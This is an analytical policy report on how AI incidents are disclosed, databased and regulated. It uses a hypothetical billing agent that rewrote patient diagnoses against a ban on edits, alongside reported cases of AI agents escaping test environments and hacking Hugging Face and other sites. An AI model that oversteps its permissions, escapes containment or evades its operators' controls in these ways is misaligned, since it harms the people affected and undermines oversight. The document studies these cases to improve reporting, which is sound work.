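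McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers translate them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This might well make products safer, but it would do little for other organisations. It would also give only limited protection against an agency like the FTC, which can demand documents that a company never meant to publish. A company worried about such demands has a reason not to write the documents at all, just as lawyers handling cyberattacks have told investigators not to produce reports.

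### Why the companies disclosed anyway

In most of these cases, outsiders already held part of the evidence. Hugging Face had published before OpenAI did. The State Department had the visa applications and Philadelphia's police had the tip, and either could have traced them eventually. Epoch could examine the traffic to its own website. Disclosing the incidents therefore did the companies little additional harm, and a company that discloses early can describe the event in its own words.

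Google waited longer. Fischer and Presta report that its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test that an outside laboratory ran, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. Independent researchers can also find evidence of incidents. In September, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) identified attempts to hack three data providers, using the public records of a web security service. It linked at least some of the activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI, and reported signs of agents at work at least two months earlier than previous reports had shown. Nolan (2026) noted in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that nobody had disclosed these attacks before.

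Anthropic's planned stock listing may have encouraged its October report. American companies that sell shares to the public can be liable to investors for leaving important facts out of their listing documents, so publishing bad news beforehand is safer. However, Anthropic had also made disclosures in July and September, and the listing does not help explain Trajectory or Epoch.

Anthropic's September disclosure is the hardest to explain by the fear that a victim would speak first. It concerned a January break-in that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed. Staff discovered the relevant transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an outside reviewer. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The company was under some pressure to disclose the incident, because METR might have found it anyway, but that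 pressure came from an arrangement Anthropic had chosen to enter.

Hospital A faces almost none of this pressure. Its billing agent damaged the hospital's own records, and the only trace outside the hospital is a batch of corrected claims that the insurer accepted. No outside evaluator reads its logs. A patient might eventually notice a wrong diagnosis, but would probably blame a doctor or a clerk. The disclosures in these cases all came from AI developers, testers or the organisations their agents had intruded on, and none came from a deployer that had bought an agent, had trouble with it and switched it off.

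### Incidents that nobody disclosed

In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared cyberattacks that listed companies had disclosed with ones they had withheld and outsiders later exposed. Share prices fell much further when a withheld attack came to light. The researchers infer that managers tend to disclose milder attacks and withhold more serious ones, and that they are more willing to disclose when investors already suspect an attack.

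Part of the larger fall may have been a penalty for concealment, because investors who learn that managers hid one problem may wonder whether they hid others. The study also includes only withheld attacks that someone later exposed. Attacks that stayed secret could have been milder or better hidden.

The AI cases fit the second half of the finding better than the first. OpenAI identified itself after Hugging Face had publicised the attack, when people were already asking whose agent was responsible. But that attack was more serious than the attempted hacks that Cable and colleagues uncovered, so it would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI disclosed its mild incidents and hid its bad ones. The comparison is also rough, because a company that has suffered a cyberattack is at least partly a victim, whereas these developers' own models did the attacking. That presumably gives the developers a stronger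 reason to keep quiet.

A few known cases can't show how often companies stay silent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers discover 100 incidents in a year, and that outsiders are likely to notice 20 of them. The developers disclose 18 of those 20, but only 4 of the other 80. They have then concealed 78 incidents, 76 of which outsiders were unlikely to notice, but the public hears about 22 from them and might reasonably think them quite open. The public would see the same 22 disclosures if developers had discovered only 25 incidents and concealed three.

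These cases also don't show whether disclosure made the companies worse off, because that depends on what would have happened if they had kept quiet. Google is the closest comparison. It said nothing publicly for nearly two months, and the FTC's confirmed subpoenas and the reported European plans both named OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google. Google's silence may not explain the difference, because OpenAI's agents had done something much larger, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had several incidents to explain. A fair comparison would need a developer that had a similar incident and never disclosed it, but nobody outside that developer would know to include it.

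## What do existing AI incident databases miss?

Public databases of AI incidents miss most problems that stay inside an organisation, because they mainly collect what journalists have already reported. Hospital B could search all of them and find nothing about the billing agent. They also rarely record which version of a system was running, how its user had set it up, or how much work it had done without problems.

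### How an event gets in

The AI Incident Database relies on people to send in published accounts, mostly news articles. Its editors decide whether an account describes an incident and whether that incident is already on file. A small group of people has made most of the submissions. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named people had made 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Most contributors send in articles they come across, though some also run searches or set up alerts.

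AIAAIC, an independent repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems, works similarly. Its editors assess each media report for relevance, impact, credibility and volume before they summarise and publish it (Dixon and Frase, 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*).

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to decide what counts as an incident. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service groups articles about the same event. The models then label each group as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or unrelated, and write the title, summary and other details. New articles can join an entry for four days. After that, the system is likely to treat further coverage as a separate event.

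MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, launched AI Incident Sharing in 2024. Organisations can use it to confidentially report incidents involving their own AI systems. MITRE removes identifying details from the reports and shares them with approved contributors. Of the four collections, this is the closest to a channel between hospital A and hospital B. But MITRE does not appear to publish the number of reports it receives, so outsiders can't tell how much organisations use it.

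| Collection | Who decides | Size | Recent growth | What an entry contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Human editors | About 1,800 incidents (November 2026) | About 60 a month | Description, date, alleged developer, deployer, systems and harmed parties, linked reports |
| AIAAIC | Human editors | Over 1,100 entries (July 2023) | No recent figure | System, technology, purpose, sector, country, developer, deployer |
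| OECD monitor | Language models | About 19,660 incidents and hazards (December 2026) | About 29 a day | Machine-written summary, type of harm, industry, country, affected groups |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | MITRE | Not public | Not public | De-identified account, for approved contributors |

The AI Incident Database is growing increasingly quickly. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 108 new incident numbers from November 2025 to January 2026, and 148 from May to July in the summer roundup. The database added another 210 in the next three and a half months, reaching number 1828 by mid-November. The OECD's monitor is still about ten times as large, but it also includes hazards and often has several entries for one event.

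### One attack, eleven entries

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how much the two databases can differ. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* collects twelve reports, including responses from both companies. The editors date the intrusion to 11 July, which they say they inferred from Hugging Face's account. Their notes run to late September, when outside researchers published a reconstruction of the attack. The record names one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also lists Hugging Face's servers among the "implicated AI systems", although they were the target.

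The OECD's monitor has at least ten entries on the attack. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) dates from 20 July, the day before OpenAI identified itself, and names no developer. The next day's entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), names OpenAI and reports that no customer data was stolen. A week later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) attributes the attack to ChatGPT and reports that the models took data. Both statements about data could be true if the agents took only internal data, but either entry alone would mislead a reader.

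Other entries get basic facts wrong. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the attack to 22 July, a date after both companies had disclosed it. OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) describes the intrusion in its summary, then concludes that no harm has occurred and classifies the event as a hazard. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), from September, combines the attack and the agents' takeover of a German programming site in a single entry.

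A reader who counted these entries might conclude that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face ten times. The AI Incident Database's record is far more useful because its editors kept updating it. But this was one of the most heavily reported AI incidents of the year, and editors have much less information about most incidents.

### What the news leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident has to pass through before it appears in a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI contributed to it, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. Incidents drop out at every stage. A shocking chatbot reply to an American user has a good chance of being included, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English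 has very little chance, because the harm is spread thinly across people who each lack the means to pursue it.

Studies that use the databases have the same bias. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. According to the paper, all three rely mainly on English-language sources and probably under-count harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. None of the 1,331 records contains a child's own account.

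The size of the bias is unknown for AI, but research on other kinds of news suggests it could be very large. A study cited in *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) found that a disaster in Africa had to kill 40 times as many people as one in Eastern Europe to get equal coverage in American media. News coverage can also be a poor guide to trends. Research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) found that coverage of each fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017, while such accidents became rarer.

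Hospital incidents appear in the AI Incident Database when hospitals make them public. In November 2026, its editors added an incident at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York after the institution notified patients that a research study had used their data in AI tools without authorisation. US health privacy law often requires such notices, but no similar rule would require hospital A to tell the public that its billing agent had rewritten diagnoses.

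### Counting without knowing how much people use AI

Hospital B can't use the databases to find out how often the billing agent goes wrong, because they don't record how much the agent is used and their incident counts are unreliable.

Mengesha and colleagues looked for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

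They also estimated how often chatbots responded this way, using OpenAI's figures on how many users discuss suicide and how well its models reply. By their estimate, American conversations that went badly rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But conversations about suicide or self-harm tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. These percentages are probably too high, because OpenAI tested its models on especially challenging conversations and the researchers applied the results to every company's chatbots, but the fall is more credible than the levels. The same problem can therefore look nearly ten times worse when measured by database entries, even though the share of conversations that went badly fell by almost half.

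Duplicates inflate the total number of entries across the databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, discarded the OECD entries that described no actual harm, and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor alone. Mengesha and colleagues had counted 9,218 entries labelled as incidents in that monitor several months earlier, so at least a third had dropped out, some of them because another database already had the incident.

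Definitions also vary, even within one database. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, but in December 2026 its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* classified a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident even though bank staff and police had stopped it before the victim lost any money. Under the definitions used here, that was a near miss. The monitor also listed the same fall in Bitcoin's price, caused by investors' fears about AI and encryption, as two separate hazards.

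People who read the same incident record can disagree about what it describes. Mengesha and colleagues asked people whether incidents matched a precise question. The raters' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), averaged 0.56 for injuries involving automated vehicles and 0.68 for harm from chatbots. Only three or four people rated each set, so these figures are rough.

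Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models label the incidents. The models agreed closely on the type of risk, with a kappa of at least 0.88, but kappa for the deployer fell as low as 0.66 in one run. Both models came from Anthropic and may share some mistakes, so their agreement could overstate the labels' accuracy. The deployer is hard to label partly because the databases use the word "deployer" differently. For example, after hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, the AI Incident Database listed the hackers as deployers alongside Meta.

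### Missing versions, causes and fixes

The databases have few of the details that hospital B would need. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and found only six compatible fields. Neither database had enough detail to identify an incident's causes or context. According to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), only premium members could access AIAAIC's data on harms. The AI Incident Database now lists the systems involved, but the record of the Hugging Face attack has no fields for those systems' tools or permissions.

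Even dates are often missing. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents closely and could find out when the harm began for only 1,036. For the other 865 (46%), they had to use the date under which a database listed the incident. Without knowing when an incident happened, a buyer can't work out which release of the software was running.

Sometimes the people who report an incident leave out the system's name for good reason. Epoch AI's account of the agents that probed its website does not name their models, because Epoch had not verified which ones Trajectory Labs had used. Leaving them out was fair to the developers, but a company that uses one of those models would not find the account, which is incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database, by searching for the model's name.

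Causes and fixes usually emerge after an incident is first reported, if at all. On 9 November, an autonomous bus carrying passengers in the Japanese city of Toyooka hit a stone wall. In a notice reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the city said the cause was unknown and promised an announcement. If the city explains the crash, someone will still have to notice the explanation and submit it to the database. The OECD's system writes its summaries when it adds an entry, so a later explanation would probably end up in a separate entry.

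### Few companies report, and few buyers seem to look

Companies rarely volunteer incidents in their filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the one public channel where researchers have counted such disclosures. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The filings are for investors, who may have no interest in a minor incident, so this figure does not show how many incidents companies tried to hide. General warnings were much more common. For 67% of the incidents in which a system failed, made an error or came under attack, the company's filings mentioned that type of risk. But a warning that AI may make mistakes would not help hospital B choose between two billing agents.

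AI incident databases miss some incidents because companies stay silent, which McGregor blames on fear of product liability, and others because developers don't know about them. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that a developer can't easily see what goes wrong when others run its model on their own computers.

There is also little sign that buyers consult the databases. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk, who described relying on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches. In financial firms, compliance teams shared news links informally. In a related survey of 44 people, 42 said they would use a dashboard of trends in AI incidents if they could trust it. This suggests interest, but people often say they would use a free tool and then don't. The researchers also spoke mainly to specialists in AI risk, and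 only two interviewees worked in healthcare, so the study offers little evidence about how hospitals choose software.

Insurers have a strong reason to want better data, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommend that insurers build a shared database that combines public incidents with private data from their customers. The group includes people from several insurance companies, so the recommendation suggests that they don't consider the public databases sufficient for setting prices.

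### Compulsory databases have gaps too

Mandatory reporting captures many incidents that would never make the news. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain companies to report a crash if an automated driving system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash meets criteria such as an injury needing hospital treatment or a specified amount of property damage. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 such reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Some crashes appear more than once because several companies may report the same crash or one company may file an update.

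NHTSA's public crash reports often lack details that would help other users. Companies can ask the agency to withhold the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions its designers intended, and Tesla has often done so. NHTSA also covers driver-assistance systems, but manufacturers vary widely in how well they detect crashes involving them. Some receive data from their cars automatically and learn of a crash within minutes, while others may hear about it only if a customer complains. A manufacturer with better monitoring can therefore report more crashes and appear to have more dangerous cars.

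The reports also don't show how far the vehicles drove. Mengesha and colleagues estimated this by scaling up the mileage of Waymo, the largest operator, according to its share of the industry. For that share, they averaged 49%, based on miles driven, and 68%, Waymo's share of the crash reports. This gave about 5.4 crashes per million miles in 2025, down from 9.4 in 2024. Using only the 49% figure would give about 4.4, and using only the 68% figure about 7.5. The rate fell in either case, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

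Waymo's share of the crash reports was also larger than its share of the miles. Its cars may crash more often than other companies' or drive on busier streets, or Waymo may detect and report more minor collisions. The reports alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Medical devices have a much older reporting system, run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, and manufacturers must also report certain malfunctions. Doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily. The FDA warns that many events go unreported and that the reports can't establish how often a device fails, partly because they don't show how often people used it.

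Reports that concern AI are particularly hard to find. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Jessica Handley and colleagues found that many reports about devices containing AI lacked enough information to determine whether the AI had contributed to the problem. Boris Babic and colleagues concluded in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) that the FDA's reporting system could not be used to properly assess the safety of such devices. One reason is that the FDA designed the system around devices that break or injure someone, so it provides no good way to describe a model that gradually becomes less accurate because a hospital's patients differ from those in its training data.

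Neither database would include hospital A's incident. The agent changed patients' diagnoses, but it was billing software, which US law excludes from its definition of a medical device.

### What better software could fix

Software could remove many of the duplicates. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that helps the AI Incident Database's editors match new reports to existing incidents, which they had been doing by hand. The tool converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranks existing incidents by their similarity to the new report, and an editor makes the final choice. Using the full description as well as the title improved the rankings by 15 to 25 percentage points. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) used language models to sort the same database's incidents by type of risk.

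Checking new entries against similar ones may not be enough to prevent duplicates. The OECD's system already does this and still produced ten entries for the Hugging Face attack, perhaps partly because it writes each summary before the facts are clear. A system that revised old entries when new facts emerged might do much better.

Even perfect database software would leave most of the gap, because incidents are lost before any report reaches a database. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the incidents reaching each of the six stages described by Mengesha and colleagues get through it. Of 1,000 incidents, about 16 would end up in a database. If the databases picked up and accepted every report, nothing would be lost at the last two stages and the number would rise to about 63. The other 937 would still be missing because people had failed to detect, recognise, record or report them.

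Deployers' own software could help detect and record incidents by logging what an agent does and counting the claims that go through without trouble. Collecting these details is mostly a technical problem, but hospital A also needs an incentive to share them. In crash reports, for example, companies have the software version on file but choose to redact it from the public version.

### Collective memory and product ratings

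The databases' maintainers could fairly reply that they did not set out to rate products. The AI Incident Database's stated purpose is to index the "collective history" of harms and near harms, and McGregor writes that he started it because there was no collective memory of AI failures. The OECD says its monitor automatically tracks "media discourse", and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* accordingly analyses the entries as patterns of news coverage.

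An incomplete record can work well as collective memory. A designer who reads one good account of an agent that altered records to get past a check can guard against that failure without knowing how common it is. But McGregor also calls the AI Incident Database "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world", which encourages people to treat its counts as measurements. Mengesha and colleagues, including McGregor, are more careful and use the counts only as a minimum.

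Buyers are most likely to go wrong when a search finds nothing. If one incident in 64 reaches a database, as in the invented example, and the billing agent has caused 20 separate incidents at different hospitals, the chance that none of them appears is

(63/64)^20 ≈ 0.73.

Hospital B would probably find no entries for the agent, and would have learned very little about whether it was safe.

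## Do today's AI reporting laws let other deployers learn of an incident?

Hospital B would learn little more from today's reporting laws than from the public databases. The laws mainly require developers to report to governments, and hardly any of that information has to reach other customers. They also cover only certain uses of AI or the most powerful models, and mostly severe harm, so the altered diagnoses would probably fall outside all of them. The official definition that best fits hospital A's problem comes from voluntary American guidance.

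### Europe's two reporting duties

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems and powerful models. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, which are AI in certain regulated products or AI used for purposes the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Article 55 applies to the most powerful general-purpose models, whatever people use them for.

Drafting a hospital's insurance claims isn't on the list, so Article 73 probably wouldn't cover the billing agent. Suppose hospital A had bought an agent to screen job applicants, a use that is on the list, and found that it had been rejecting qualified women. This could be a serious incident, because the definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 26, hospital A would have to inform the developer first, then the importer or distributor and the national authority. The developer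 would have up to 15 days to file a full report with the authority. The hospital would have to file the report itself only if it couldn't reach the developer. The authority would then notify the European Commission and have seven days to take any measures it thought necessary, including a recall.

This procedure does not include hospital B, and the Act requires authorities to protect confidential business information. Hospital B might still learn something through Article 20, which requires a developer with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules to correct or withdraw it, and to inform distributors and, "where applicable", deployers. This is the closest any of these laws comes to a warning for hospital B, but it would reach only existing customers, so the developer would not have to tell hospital B anything if it were still deciding whether to buy the agent. The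 developer is also the first to judge whether the system breaks the rules. If it blamed hospital A's instructions, it could conclude that it did not have to correct the system or inform anyone.

The Act also sets up a public database of many high-risk systems, which will show whether each is on the market, withdrawn or recalled. Hospital B could see that a product had been withdrawn or recalled but not why, much as a minimal job reference confirms only when a clerk left.

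Article 73 applies to very little yet, because lawmakers have postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2028 for regulated products.

Article 55, which already applies, requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, adds deadlines of two to fifteen days depending on the harm, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers that follow the code also promise updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

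Under the code, a report covers the chain of events, the model involved, the likely cause and any relevant patterns in the developer's monitoring, including near misses. Hospital B could use much of this, but the report goes to the AI Office. Developers also promise to tell customers and others how to report incidents to them, but the code includes no promise that they will share the combined results with customers.

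### State laws for the largest models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest developers can afford. Fischer and Presta explain that these companies must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The 15-day reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

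Most kinds of critical safety incident require that somebody has already died or been injured, or that a catastrophic risk has led to harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than forty altered billing records would cause.

The office may pass developers' reports to other parts of government, but the reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027 it must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. If it receives only one or two reports in a year, an anonymous summary will have to leave out nearly everything that would help a customer recognise the product.

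New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, both laws shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of an incident.

Matias and Zhang criticise New York's law for covering developers based on how much computing power they use and how much money they spend on training. The company that built the billing agent probably did not train its model, so it would have no duty to report. The model's developer might have that duty but never hear from hospital A. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it is used, and would extend reporting to every company between the model and its users. By those criteria, an agent that can edit patients' records would deserve attention even if its model were small.

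| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most powerful models | California | New York (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developer files the full report; deployer informs the developer and the authority | Model developer | Model developer | Model developer |
| Trigger | Serious harm, or breach of fundamental-rights law | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the code | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Essentially as in California |
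| Deadline | 2 to 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who reads the report | National authority; the Commission is notified | AI Office | Emergency office, and other government bodies it chooses | State AI office |
| Protection for the reporter | Confidentiality, no immunity | Confidentiality, no immunity | Exempt from public-records law, no immunity | No immunity |
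| What other deployers must receive | Notice of corrective action, for existing customers | Nothing | Anonymised yearly summary | No direct notice |

### What silence costs a developer

None of these laws protects a developer from being sued over what it reports. As Hoefer points out, a plaintiff could use a candid account of what failed and what the company's engineers knew at the time.

Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, give California's maximum fine as $1 million per violation. Kaplow and Shavell's condition for self-reporting shows how little that may achieve. Suppose that the state has a one in ten chance of learning about an incident that a developer failed to report. If reporting carries no penalty of its own, a developer that cares only about the average cost will report if

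*x* ≤ 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000,

where *x* is what the report adds to its expected litigation costs. Even if the state were certain to find out, silence would be cheaper whenever *x* exceeded $1 million, which a single product liability suit could easily do.

Companies don't usually decide whether to obey a clear legal duty by weighing the likely penalty, and breaking one would bring bad publicity and perhaps further lawsuits. The small fine probably matters most when the duty is unclear. If lawyers can plausibly argue that an event doesn't meet the definition, a developer has little financial reason to report it just in case.

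California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly has less to report. This gap could be large, and a 72-hour deadline would not close it. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at the leading developers thought it possible that their companies' models had escaped from test environments hundreds or even thousands of times over the summer.

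### Testing the laws on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good test of these laws because it was serious and much is now known about it. GovAI reports that California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. That reading of the law seems reasonable. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The closest category of reportable incident was a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. But the models could bypass OpenAI's controls without deceiving anyone, and the law also requires the deception to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

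OpenAI notified the EU of the attack, but it may not have had to. Fischer and Presta note that the attack caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property, so it arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

According to Fischer and Presta, no escape by an AI agent has clearly met California's threshold so far. New York and Illinois will therefore require faster reports of a kind of event that may not have happened yet. High thresholds may make sense for a state emergency office, which needs to hear about catastrophes quickly and could miss a serious report among many minor ones. But they exclude most of the incidents a buyer could learn from.

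The report to the EU would not have warned other users of OpenAI's models either, because it went to the AI Office. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent researchers and voluntary disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators. If all of them had kept quiet, other companies using the same models would have learned nothing from California and nothing directly from the EU.

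Older American laws cover some AI incidents. According to Merken and Scarcella, publicly traded companies must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and state laws require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. But if no such rule applies, a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public. Hospital A probably has no clear duty either, because the agent changed patients' data without exposing it to outsiders.

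### What GovAI and Carnegie would change

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses, and to incidents during training, testing and a developer's internal use of its models. It also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious events. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failures, and someone would have to check that they fixed them.

Including near misses would make a large difference if AI events resemble the hospital errors that Wei and Heim describe, because a law triggered only by major harm would miss more than 99% of events. But near misses are easier to overlook or explain away, because a blocked action leaves no victim. A company that decides what counts as a near miss can avoid reporting one, just as a hospital can avoid reporting a doctor's suspension by making it 30 days instead of 31.

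GovAI proposes piloting safe harbors to encourage candid, early reports. A pilot seems sensible because the evidence from other fields is mixed and the details matter.

GovAI also wants lessons "shared across industry", but it seems mainly concerned with developers. It complains that current rules do not require investigators' findings to be shared "with other developers". Hospital B would benefit indirectly from better models, but it would still not know which permission had led to trouble at hospital A.

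*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is more sympathetic to California's approach. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that regulate early may choose bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. It lets developers design their own precautions, requires them to disclose how they manage risk and gives officials some means of checking. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and must decide how to sort the reports it gets.

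By that standard, SB 53 did poorly on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had evidence of the kind of failure that worries lawmakers, and the law did not require it to hand any over. Lowering the reporting threshold would help with this, but it would also give a small state office many more reports to sort. It would not by itself help deployers, because both sets of proposals mainly address what governments and developers need.

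### "Control incidents" in the federal guidance

In October 2026, NIST (the federal body that develops technical standards), the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with advanced AI agents. The guidance refers to advanced AI as "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but must serve to define the agent's task or keep people in charge. An event can qualify without harming anyone outside the organisation. A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably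 foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

What happened at Hospital A fits this definition well. The agent changed diagnoses even though the hospital had forbidden edits and nobody had told it to make them. One of the guidance's examples is an agent that exploits "a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error", which describes a login with unnecessary edit access well. The agent's attempt to edit an allergy list a week earlier, which the records system blocked, was probably a near-miss.

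The definition leaves out actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the agent reads. Such an attack is a different problem for investigators, because the agent was following somebody's orders. Hospital B would care much less about the distinction, because a login that allows edits is dangerous whether the agent misuses it unprompted or on an attacker's instructions. An incident history should therefore include both.

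The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it says some practices may also apply to deployers. In a press release, NSA (2026) went further and "strongly" encouraged all organisations that use such systems to adopt the practices. The press release also describes control incidents as actions with "real-world impacts", which could lead a reader to leave out events that the guidance includes.

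The reporting practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer reports that the guidance creates channels for telling NIST, the NSA and CISA about incidents and near misses. The guidance also recommends that organisations preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with and analyse the root cause. An organisation that did all this would have most of what hospital B needs. But nothing has happened to hospital B yet, so it is not an affected party in the ordinary sense and would have to rely on whatever hospital A or the government chose to publish.

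The guidance can still spread lessons without identifying the products involved. It advises organisations to give an agent only the access its task requires. If hospital B followed that advice, it would give the billing agent a read-only login even if it had never heard of hospital A. But security experts have given the same advice for years, and hospital A still gave its agent edit access. A specific warning about the product hospital B is about to install would be harder to ignore.

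NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May meeting with more than 400 participants, lists incident information sharing as an area for future work and calls for clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. Both issues matter more to hospital A than any deadline in the state laws.

### The task force's demands

The White House's Super Intelligence Force has been firmer than the guidance. After Anthropic's October disclosures, it told developers to report incidents immediately and warned, as quoted by Stan, that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". No federal law appears to require such reports in general, so the demand depends mostly on the government's other powers over these companies and on their wish to keep its goodwill.

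Hoefer reports that at its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force also set up three subcommittees, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). One works with companies that run essential infrastructure, another handles incident reporting and response, and the third examines law enforcement.

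Developers may hesitate to admit mistakes to a body that also deals with law enforcement. Pilots were similarly wary of reporting their mistakes to the FAA until NASA took over collecting the reports. Nothing published so far about Michael's process describes a separate body, like NASA, to receive reports, or a way for other users of a model to hear about them.

Deployers also lack an obvious contact. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts noted CISA's absence from the task force and warned that this could hamper its work with operators of critical infrastructure. *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the government had announced a separate group in July, in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities. That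 group connects developers with some deployers, but a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, and Hospital A's experience with the billing agent might not count as one.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported the latest commitments on 6 December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Auditors could find incidents that a developer has missed or hidden, much as Anthropic found its January break-in while preparing material for METR. That could make it riskier for developers to stay silent, but the auditors will not read hospital A's logs.

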